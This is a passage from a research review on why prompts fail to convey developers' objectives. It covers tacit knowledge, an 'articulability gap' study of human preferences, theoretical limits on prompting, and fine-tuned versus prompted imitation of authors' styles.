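Every prompt leaves some details open. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and distinguished several reasons for this. For example, a developer who wants candid but kind replies about cakes may not care whether a reply mentions the icing or the sponge first. They may also expect replies never to comment on the baker's weight, but not have said so. And they may need to read several replies before they know how much humour feels right.

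The developer hasn't stated the rule about weight but could do so in one sentence. The right amount of humour may be impossible to put into words, if the developer can pick out the good replies but can't explain why they chose them.

People leave a lot unsaid even when they know exactly what they want. In an experiment described in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), annotators who had to convey a complete instruction to a model through a chat interface passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people videos of household tasks and had them write the instruction they would give to another person. People compressed their instructions more for larger tasks. Robots did fairly well when they had to work out from the scene which object a phrase referred to, but much less well when the instruction left out the action or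 the separate steps.

A capable model can work out some unstated requirements itself. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can listen to a podcast together, with one earbud each. The model should also switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each person hears only one channel, and centre the left-right balance, which is off-centre in the user's settings. The request mentions neither requirement, but the model can find both by checking the settings.

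The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%. These figures probably understate what models can do with ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. The models are also about a year old. Many failures came from models acting without first looking for available information.

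Like the steering benchmarks, this one can't test objectives that can't be put into words, because all its requirements are written down. The tests by Yang and colleagues have the same limit, but they show that developers are poor judges of which requirements need stating. When the researchers left out requirements taken from developers' prompts, the models still met 65.2% of them almost perfectly. An optimiser that chose which requirements to state cut the prompts' length by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8 points. Leaving out requirements the model would meet anyway therefore makes room for those that need stating.

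### Trouble with writing prompts

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) named the difficulty of writing prompts that produce good output. Ram and colleagues summarise this gulf as not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect from it. A user who can't picture the possible outputs has nothing definite to describe, so the difficulty is more than a lack of words.

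Surveys are a weak way to measure the problem, because students who leave something out of a prompt without noticing would not report it. In *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 234 students, and between 66% and 72% agreed with each of five statements that they were good at some aspect of prompting. Only about 30 described any difficulty, and 12 of them mentioned a mismatch between the prompt and what they had meant. Fan and Liu also cite a 2023 study in which people without AI expertise mostly used trial and error rather than working out why a prompt had failed.

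Writing seems especially hard to specify. *DimSteer* (2026) attributes this to the changes writers want, which are often in style, rhetoric or feeling rather than fact. Its interface therefore shows users some dimensions along which the text could vary, and they adjust the ones they recognise as relevant. This would help when a person can recognise an objective but not describe it, though the system must still find and label the right dimension.

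### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, and he thought that even scientific discovery depends on it.

The sociologist Harry Collins later described several sources of such knowledge, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on two of them. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from having and using a body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, whose norms change too often for anyone to write them down, so people learn it by taking part. Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of a genuine love letter. If someone published a formula for writing one, letters that followed it would soon stop counting as genuine.

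Written rules also depend on tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A prompt is also a set of written rules, so a developer whose model keeps misreading an instruction may gain little from adding sentences.

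These accounts give reasons to expect that some objectives will be hard to put into words, but they do not provide a way to tell how much of an objective a description leaves out.

### How the articulability gap study works

Spangher and colleagues estimated which objectives are hard to put into words by comparing models that predict people's choices from different information. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, and nearly all the rest are votes, likes and other engagement available only as totals. The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or whether readers upvoted a joke.

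People had already made all the judgments for their own purposes. The researchers preferred these to specially collected ratings partly because people who know they are being watched tend to fall back on preferences they can state. But such choices are noisy. A paper's citations, for example, measure attention as well as quality.

The study compares three predictors:

- The first uses only programs, which can check such things as whether code passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged.
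- The second adds written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a proof. A language model, usually Gemma 4 31B, reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
- The third, the full model, is a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on the texts and the choices themselves, with or without the criterion scores, whichever works better.

The researchers compare the predictors by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The gaps are then

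verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs)

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

Predictable tasks leave more room for a gap, so the study also reports the share of the learnable preference that the stated criteria and programs capture:

articulated share = [AUC(programs and criteria) − 0.5] / [AUC(full model) − 0.5]

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories in response to a premise, the task is to predict which stories readers upvoted. Programs alone reach an AUC of 0.609. Adding criteria raises this to 0.650, or 0.665 after several more rounds of searching for useful ones. The full model reaches 0.792, which is 0.292 better than guessing (0.5). The stated criteria and programs account for 0.165 of that improvement, or 57%, and the remaining 0.127 is the articulability gap.

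### Differences between fields

The table gives results for seven of the tasks.

| Choice predicted | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes merged on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Upvotes for jokes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
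| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Bounties for mathematics answers | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |

The articulated share was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Single tasks can fall well below the figure for their field, as merged code changes do. Taste matters even in mathematics, where checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer a questioner would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55), while criteria about clear and brief argument predicted it better (about 0.65).

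The result for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is a real comic technique. The other was how likely the joke was to go viral. This nearly restates the outcome, and a judge can apply it only by using its existing knowledge of what people share. Spangher and colleagues accept that articulability depends on the reader in this way. Some of the 85% therefore reflects the judge model's prior knowledge of jokes rather than the content of the criteria.

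### Experts and crowds

Selections by editors and prize juries were generally easier to articulate than popular votes. The median articulability gap was 0.022 for expert selections, 0.044 for decisions by a gatekeeper such as a conference or a code maintainer, and 0.047 for votes and other crowd measures. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each judgment (rank correlation 0.46). This fits Collins's account of collective knowledge, though the number of people explains only a modest part of the variation.

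The clearest contrast is between Reddit votes, where Spangher and colleagues found an articulability gap of 43% of the learnable preference, and Wigleaf's annual list of the best very short stories, where they found no gap. But the Wigleaf data had only 1,568 stories, and the full model did slightly worse than the stated criteria (0.593 against 0.605). This makes the contrast less convincing, because there may have been too little data to learn the editors' taste.

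Some of what seems hard to put into words is disagreement between groups. The study's largest gap was in predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities, including r/books and r/nosleep. The criteria and programs scored 0.606 on this task, and the full model scored 0.889. When the researchers weighted the same criteria separately for each community, the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' norms could largely be put into words, but they differed between communities. Weighting the criteria separately by subfield in eight other tasks did not close the gap.

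### Could better criteria or judges close the gap?

The researchers may have missed some good criteria, though they used four automatic search methods and a collection of 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it levelled off at about 0.668.

They also adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and μ is the estimated chance that the next proposed criterion is new, then

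value of missing criteria ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and 60% of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would be worth at most 0.006. This bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, with a separate allowance for rare exceptions. For selecting conference papers for special presentation, the bound was larger than the gap, so better criteria might close the gap completely. Also, no expert wrote criteria specially for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might do better than an automatic search.

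Weak judges don't seem to explain the gap. Rewording the criteria to suit each judge added at most 0.05, and the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Combining the scores in more complex ways made no difference.

Spurious cues are a more serious problem. On r/WritingPrompts, a story's posting time and place in the thread predicted its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Early stories presumably get more readers, and the full model could have learned to recognise them from their wording. Among stories posted at a similar point in the thread, the gap was about 30% smaller.

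The researchers also adjusted the full model's scores for 70 features they considered irrelevant to quality, such as the number of blank lines. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's limit of 0.668. With the adjusted AUC, the stated criteria and programs would account for about 70%, instead of 57%, of the learnable preference in these votes.

They repeated this adjustment on other tasks, thirteen in all. The full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three, and in one of those the lead was too small to distinguish from noise. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative, because the adjustment also removes real differences in quality that are correlated with an irrelevant feature. For example, longer stories may also be better. That is reasonable, but it leaves only the gaps for story votes and citations as having passed the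 strictest test.

### What the criteria miss

Many of the qualities that the criteria miss can be named. Two annotators compared texts that the full model rated highly but the criteria did not with texts where the two ratings were closer. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could recognize these qualities but found it hard to describe them further.

Another experiment suggests that readers' standard of judgment is harder to put into words than the qualities of the texts they judge. A language model that wasn't shown the votes summarised each Reddit story in 60 words. A predictor trained on the full stories and the votes had outperformed the criteria, and one trained on the summaries and the votes kept 77% of that advantage. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the summaries made almost no difference. The model could therefore describe most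 of what readers responded to in any particular story. The criteria didn't specify which of these things readers would like, and the predictor had to learn that from the votes.

These omissions affect which text a model would choose. When the full model and the criteria picked different stories for the same premise, the readers' favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's. For citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

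Spangher and colleagues also compared the two predictors on text written by language models. For each premise, they generated 18 stories, added the human ones, and had both predictors rank them all. On average, the full model's top-ranked story came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. Selecting for stated qualities therefore loses more of the unstated ones than the other way round. They compare this result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

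The difference is modest, and no person judged the generated stories. The researchers did not train a model on either set of preferences, so it is uncertain how far such training would make a model drift. But the direction of the difference is plausible. The criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. It is easy to ask for subtext in a prompt, but much harder to state how much of it readers want, and where.

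### From predicting choices to prompting a model

A large articulability gap doesn't prove that a prompt will fail, because a model may supply a quality the prompt doesn't ask for, having seen many examples of what people like during training. The researchers found some evidence of this when they asked the judge model for the outcome without giving it any criteria. Its answers predicted citations with an AUC of 0.835, far above the 0.724 that the criteria and programs achieved. The judge may have remembered some famous papers, but a short request can evidently draw on knowledge that a long list of criteria leaves out.

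This did not work for the Reddit stories, where the judge scored only 0.607 when asked directly, below the criteria's score. So a prompt to write a story that readers will love may not get much help from what the model already knows about these readers, at least with a judge of this size.

A small gap doesn't guarantee success either, because a model that recognises a good joke may be unable to write one. The 57% for the Reddit stories also came from up to 144 criteria, far more than the nineteen requirements that models struggled to follow in Yang and colleagues' tests. A prompt of practical length would have to leave out most of the criteria, so the articulated share is probably closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what written criteria can convey in a prompt. The study didn't compare stories written from the best available prompt with stories from a model trained on readers' choices.

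Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap before deciding how to align a model. They think instructions and rubrics will probably be enough if the gap is small. For a large gap, they suggest training on real choices, and leaving the judgment to people if training also fails. More speculatively, they suggest that AI may never match people at some tasks, such as writing meant to show a shared understanding between author and reader.

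The first recommendation is sensible but hard to turn into a threshold. On a mathematics site, the articulability gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes. Yet choosing answers by the stated criteria lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points for accepted answers and 1.4 for votes, probably because the answers competing to be accepted were closer in quality.

A developer also needs a lot of data to detect a gap. On two tasks about which answers earned a bounty, the adjusted gap was indistinguishable from zero when the full model was trained on an eighth of the data, or roughly 2,400 answers. The gap appeared only as the researchers added more. A team with only a few hundred examples could easily conclude that its prompt captures everything, when the 
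trained model has had too few examples to learn what the prompt misses.

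## Is there a theoretical limit to what a prompt can convey?

There are limits to what a prompt can convey, but ordinary prompts come nowhere near most of the proven ones. A 1,000-token prompt has room for about 17,000 bits, so the usual difficulty is putting the objective into words. Models also have their own limits, particularly with very long prompts and with targets unlike anything in their training. Some proofs show that a prompt can make a model compute anything, but they rely on specially built models or on prompts that no ordinary user could write. The evidence is mostly mathematical, with a few experiments on small networks and open language models.

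### The prompt as a channel

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat a prompt as a message sent through a channel. The user has a task θ in mind and turns it into a prompt c. The system interprets the prompt, perhaps shortening it or filtering it for safety, which gives an internal version Z. A solver then produces the answer from Z:

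θ → c → Z → answer

The split between interpreter and solver is a way of analysing the process, and a real model need not contain these two parts. Each step can lose information about the task, but no step can add any unless the system has another source, such as a memory of earlier conversations. If two tasks lead to the same Z, the solver has to treat them alike, however capable it is.

One example is a patient who describes pain to a medical chatbot. The true severity θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Each point covers a range of width Δ = 0.1, so severities of 0.61 and 0.69 both become a 7. The right intensity of treatment varies around θ with variance σ², because patients differ. The loss is the same measure of distance between distributions that context distillation minimises. For a prediction centred on μ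 instead of θ, it is

loss = (θ − μ)² / 2σ²

When the patient reports a 7, the best available prediction is the midpoint, 0.65. The average squared distance from the midpoint of a range is Δ²/12, so

expected loss = Δ² / 24σ² = 1 / (2400σ²)

A finer scale can reduce this loss, which a larger model or more medical data can't do. With a hundred points instead of ten, Δ is 0.01 and the expected loss falls a hundredfold, to 1/(240,000σ²).

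Whether the loss matters depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, the ten-point scale causes a loss of about 0.04, so the model typically gives the actual outcome about 4% less probability than it should. If σ is 0.01, the loss is about 4.2, and the model typically gives the actual outcome only about 1/65 of the probability it should.

The loss in this example comes from the scale rather than from language. The patient could write "6.4 out of 10" or compare the pain to a broken wrist. But the extra digit helps only if the patient can tell a 6.4 from a 6.5, and most people probably can't.

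### Two floors on the error

Mguni and colleagues generalise the example to a family of K equally likely tasks. They assume that no single way of responding suits two of these tasks, so that for any pair, the average loss across both is at least δ. They also assume that Z carries at most B bits of information about which task the user has in mind. If a share α of all requests comes from this family, the average loss is at least

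α · δ · [ 1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K ]

whenever the bracket is positive. This is the expressivity floor. The bracket comes from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for guessing among K options from limited information. For example, it takes 10 bits to tell 1,024 tasks apart. If only 4 bits get through, the solver mistakes the task at least half the time, and the loss is at least αδ/2. Once 9 bits get through, the theorem no longer guarantees any loss.

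The assumption about pairs matters a lot because two developers who want slightly different amounts of humour in replies about cakes might both accept the same reply. In that case, δ and the floor are both close to zero.

The other floor concerns admissible outputs, and it applies even if the system understands the task perfectly. Here the assumption is that safety rules or other policies confine the system to a set of permitted predictions, that this set is never empty, and that the system never leaves it. If the ideal prediction lies outside the set, the loss is at least the distance to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of needing urgent care, but a cautious policy caps the system's estimate at 60%. The loss is then

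0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

If this happens in a tenth of all cases, the average loss is at least 0.023.

This result is almost true by definition, since a system that isn't allowed to give the right answer won't give it. It also applies beyond prompting, because a fine-tuned model under the same cap would have the same loss. A better prompt might even remove the cap in some cases. In Mguni and colleagues' example, the cap can depend on the context, such as whether structured evidence is missing, and a user could supply that evidence. Jailbreaks also show that real safety training is less strict than the assumed cap.

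### How much a prompt can carry

The expressivity floor exists for any finite B, because there is always some larger family of tasks that B bits can't separate. Mguni and colleagues therefore conclude that prompting alone can't make a model a universal problem solver. They don't claim that prompting fails on every task, and how much the result matters in practice depends on how large B is.

The length of a prompt sets only a very loose limit on what it can convey. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17, so a 1,000-token prompt can carry at most about 17,000 bits. For the theorem to guarantee a loss at that capacity, the family would need more than 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ tasks, a number with over 5,000 digits. Readable text carries much less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but even a tenth of the capacity could distinguish 2¹⁷⁰⁰ tasks.

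B can still be small, because it counts only the information about the task that gets from the user to the solver. A user may write the same sentence to ask for different things, or the system may drop an important detail when it summarises. When the objective is tacit, some of the information never gets into the text, as the articulability gap for votes on Reddit stories suggests.

If so, a longer prompt won't solve the problem, and the user needs another way to convey the information. Mguni and colleagues suggest images, structured prompts and repeated rounds of feedback. Images have limits too, since the model compresses them into a finite internal representation, but they may convey things the user can't describe.

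The model's existing knowledge makes the problem easier. The theorem assumes the K tasks are equally likely, but some real tasks are far more common than others, and a few words can identify a common one. "Fix the spelling" specifies thousands of possible corrections in three words because the model has already learned how to spell.

### Very long and very short prompts

Counting bits assumes that the model uses everything in its context. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it can. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, unlike a soft prompt, which consists of trained vectors that need not correspond to any token. The study covers transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and uses one fixed prompt for all the queries in a task.

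If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, two queries of the same length that end in the same token produce nearly the same output. This happens because attention divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens so far. If it divided the weight equally, a 100-token query would get 10% of it after a 900-token prompt and only 0.1% after a 99,900-token prompt. A trained model can give the query more than an equal share, but only within limits, so after a sufficiently long prompt the query has almost no effect on the output. For ten such queries with ten different answers, the average loss is then at least about ln 10, no better than choosing among the answers at random.

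The proof shows that every transformer has such a length, but gives no figure for any real model. The length could easily be longer than any context window in use.

Short prompts have the opposite weakness, because their influence on each new token fades as the answer grows. A prompt much shorter than the answer therefore barely changes the average loss per token. However, the proof compares the model with and without the prompt at each position in the same answer. In actual use, a short prompt can still be useful because it can change how the answer begins, and the model then continues from that beginning. This explanation fits the in-context alignment experiments, where base models needed their examples mainly at the start of a reply.

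Yu and colleagues also tested prompts of different lengths on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The short prompt was a request for a strict step-by-step proof. The medium one gave the core idea of the problem's solution in about a tenth of the solution's length. The long one contained these hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved on a single attempt.

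| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short instruction | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints came from the solutions, so the large improvement over no prompt is weak evidence about the effect of prompt length. Comparing one hint with ninety is more useful. Each model solved between 7 and 16 fewer problems when the 89 irrelevant hints were included, and one model answered a question about logarithms with a counting method from another problem's hint. Still, all four models did much better with the long prompt than with none, so the prompt distracted them but didn't make them lose track of the question.

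The short instruction did not change any of the totals, even when the models had ten attempts at each problem. An exact match in all eight comparisons is surprising, since random sampling alone would normally change a few results. However, the instruction tended to delay the first error in the models' answers, as the theory predicts.

Even if a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether some prompt of reasonable length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. No known method solves every such problem quickly, though a search may work well on ordinary cases. They also proved that the number of examples needed to guarantee that a prompt will work on new queries grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The guarantee covers the worst case, including prompts chosen to fit the examples, so a developer who tunes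 a long prompt on a handful of examples has little assurance that it will work on others.

### How much a prompt can store

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, studied how many arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs a transformer can learn from a prompt without any change to its weights. For a prompt of m_p tokens and outputs of m tokens each, their bound puts the number of pairs k at about

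k ≤ C · m_p / m, where C = log(3Lr / ε) / log(r / 3ε)

Here L limits how sharply the model's output can change with its input, r is the maximum length of a token's vector, and ε is the permitted error. Beyond this number, the share of possible outputs that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially.

The proof works by counting the prompts that have distinct effects. Because of L, two prompts that differ only slightly have nearly the same effect, so this number is finite, and it is too small to cover all the combinations of outputs. For example, if r is 30, ε is 1 and L is 1,000, then C is about 5, and a 1,000-token prompt could store at most about 500 ten-token outputs. L may be far larger in a real model, but C grows only with the logarithm of L.

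The pairs in this proof are arbitrary, like the names and numbers in a phone book. Conveying a rule takes a much shorter prompt. The instruction to translate into French covers an unlimited number of pairs, because the model's weights already contain the skill. The bound therefore matters most for an objective that consists of many separate judgments with no rule the model can recognise, which may be true of some kinds of taste.

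Meyer and colleagues also proved that every transformer has a ceiling on what it can memorise from a prompt of any length. The ceiling seems far too high to explain why models perform worse with long contexts, although they present it as a formal explanation of this. Ignoring smaller terms, it is about (2Lr)^d, where d is the number of entries in a token's vector. BERT-base, an early and small language model, has a d of 768 and an r of roughly 30, so even if L were only 1, the ceiling would have more than 1,300 digits. Distraction by irrelevant text, as in the AIME test, is a more plausible explanation for the decline.

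### When an optimal prompt exists

A prompt might also fail because of what the model learned in pre-training. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, analyse an ideal model that has learned to predict text from many different sources, or tasks. Before each token, it weighs the predictions for every task τ by how probable that task is, given the context so far:

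P(next | context) = Σ P(next | τ, context) · P(τ | context)

A prompt works by changing how much weight the model gives to each task that pre-training covered. If the target is one of those tasks, some sufficiently long prompt will move almost all the weight to it, and the model will then predict as well as possible. In general, no such prompt exists if the target is a mixture of tasks or a task that needs substantially new behaviour.

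Genewein and colleagues showed this with small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network), trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. After k heads in n flips of such a coin, the best prediction is that the next flip has a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads.

One target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A long prompt with about 20% heads would keep the predicted probability of heads near 0.2. No sequence of six flips worked well enough, but a soft prompt of six vectors did, in both types of network.

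The other target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances. The best predictions start by giving both possibilities equal weight, then quickly shift toward the correct one as flips are observed. A long prompt with 20% heads pushes the network's predictions toward 20%, which is wrong for the 80% coin, while a long prompt with 50% heads pushes them toward 50%, which is wrong for both. The distribution over possible biases can have only one peak, and this target needs two. No prompt of six tokens or vectors achieved the best possible predictions, and a control test with 25 gave the same result. Training all the network's weights did, as did training a small set of added weights in the transformer.

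An assistant can face a similar problem when it has to find out whether a user is a beginner or an expert. Example conversations with experts may teach it to treat everyone as an expert. But a language model has an advantage over the coin network, whose only input was coin flips. A developer can tell the model in words that the user may be either a beginner or an expert, and the model has read many such descriptions.

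The theory allows this exception. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can produce any desired mixture of coins if the model's training included predictors that treat the prompt as a program for constructing the mixture. They call this construction artificial and unrelated to how developers train current models, though following written instructions looks like a loose version of it. They also show that the Solomonoff mixture, a theoretical universal predictor, can approximate any computable target given a suitable prompt. That prompt may have to be extremely long, and nobody knows whether a short one would work.

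Nobody has a full description of the tasks a large model's training covered, so it is also hard to say which tasks are substantially new to it. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which prompts and prefixes brought out existing skills but could fail on tasks that needed new patterns of attention. This is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. However, soft prompts don't fit the theory completely, because they made even an untrained transformer predict the two-coin target fairly well, though its predictions got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning.

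### Proofs that prompting is universal

Other results seem to show that prompts have no limits. In *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved that prompting is Turing complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple two-tape machine that can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol. The transformer runs the program one step at a time and records its progress in a chain of reasoning.

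Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic and an unlimited chain of reasoning. Its attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens, so a long prompt can't dilute it as Yu and colleagues describe. With this kind of attention, a tiny change in the input can completely change the output, so the counting argument from Meyer and colleagues doesn't apply either. The proofs therefore don't contradict one another.

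Several other proofs show that suitable transformers can approximate any sufficiently smooth function through prompts. These proofs also rely on specially constructed weights, and sometimes on enormous prompts. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one construction needs a prompt length of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short input-output pairs.

More recently, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used an existing model to simulate a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the computer reads the first two symbols, adds one or two to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first. With 1,857 such rules, it can run any program. An automated search found a system prompt with which a Llama 4 model applied every rule correctly. A surrounding procedure stored the string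 and gave it to the model one part at a time, so the model's context window didn't limit the available memory.

Networks with random weights could do the same after the researchers trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. Universality therefore can't explain why trained models are useful. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that training improves "programmability", the ease of finding a suitable prompt. They conclude that when a language model fails at a task, the cause is the prompt rather than an inherent limit on what the model can compute. This is true in principle, but it doesn't much help a user who can't write the program. The Llama model only looked up rules, and all the information about what to compute had to come from the input.

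The same distinction applies to tacit objectives. The fine-tuned model that predicted votes on Reddit stories computes a function, so some prompt would make the transformer built by Qiu and colleagues compute it too. One such prompt would list the fine-tuned model's 8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight and 17 bits per token, it would be about 7.5 billion tokens long. Much of that would encode general knowledge of language, which a trained model already has, so a far shorter prompt might be enough for one. But whoever wrote it would still need the information about readers' taste that the fine-tuned model got from their votes.

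## Do examples or training succeed where descriptions fail?

For literary style, training succeeded where a detailed prompt failed. When models were prompted with a description of an author's style and twenty excerpts, expert readers preferred imitations written by humans. After a model was fine-tuned on the author's books, the same readers preferred its imitations to the human ones. Examples in a prompt also convey style better than instructions do, but the benefit can level off after about five examples. Some of the advantage of training probably comes from removing habits learned in post-training, rather than from conveying something that words can't. These writing experiments used models from 2024 and 2025.

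### Imitating fifty authors

Style is a good test because critics can describe an author's prose at length, but a writer who follows that description may still sound nothing like the author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

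Writers and models received the same prompts, each containing twenty excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of the passage to write. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reproduces the prompt for Ottessa Moshfegh, which describes her characters as amoral, frank and bleakly funny.

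GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from these prompts alone. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's complete works into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained that author's copy to write the passages from their summaries. They left the passages that the test was based on out of the training data.

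The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. For quality, participants chose the better-written text. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the text closer to it.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, then

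odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Squaring makes these ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI text 74% of the time. The table gives both figures, with the percentages for the prompted models calculated from their odds ratios.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
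| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The trained readers clearly preferred the human texts to the prompted AI texts on both style and quality. The general readers had no significant preference on style and preferred the AI texts on quality. But the general readers hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their lack of preference on style is weak evidence that the prompted imitations were good. The trained readers agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.58 on style.

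After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI texts. Readers chose the model's text more than half the time on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. The median cost was $81 per author, which covers fine-tuning and 100,000 words of raw output but not editing that output into a book. At the study's price of $25 per million training tokens, that implies about three million tokens of each author's writing. Fine-tuning on larger bodies of work cost more but did not produce better imitations.

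### What the experiment leaves open

The human texts were also imitations, so the result shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a talented early-career writer can. It doesn't show that readers prefer the model's writing to the author's own.

Fine-tuning also used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt did, so its advantage may come from the extra text, from training on it, or from both. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one 450-word passage, which is too short to show whether the style would hold up over a chapter. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared AI and human translations of 8,000-word excerpts and valued the human ones more. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book than the human ones did. Translation is a different task, but these results are a reason for caution about very short samples.

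Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support, but it tested whether readers like AI prose rather than whether a model can imitate someone. In the quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. According to the quiz's introduction, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the AI rewrote existing passages in "its own voice". A current frontier model might do much better from the same prompts, so it is uncertain how much of the gap would remain.

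### How far examples in a prompt go

Famous authors are relatively easy to imitate by prompting, since models were probably trained on a lot of text by and about them. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people across news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. The models received a summary of what to write, either alone or with five samples of the person's writing. A classifier then predicted whether the result and the person's real text had the same author.

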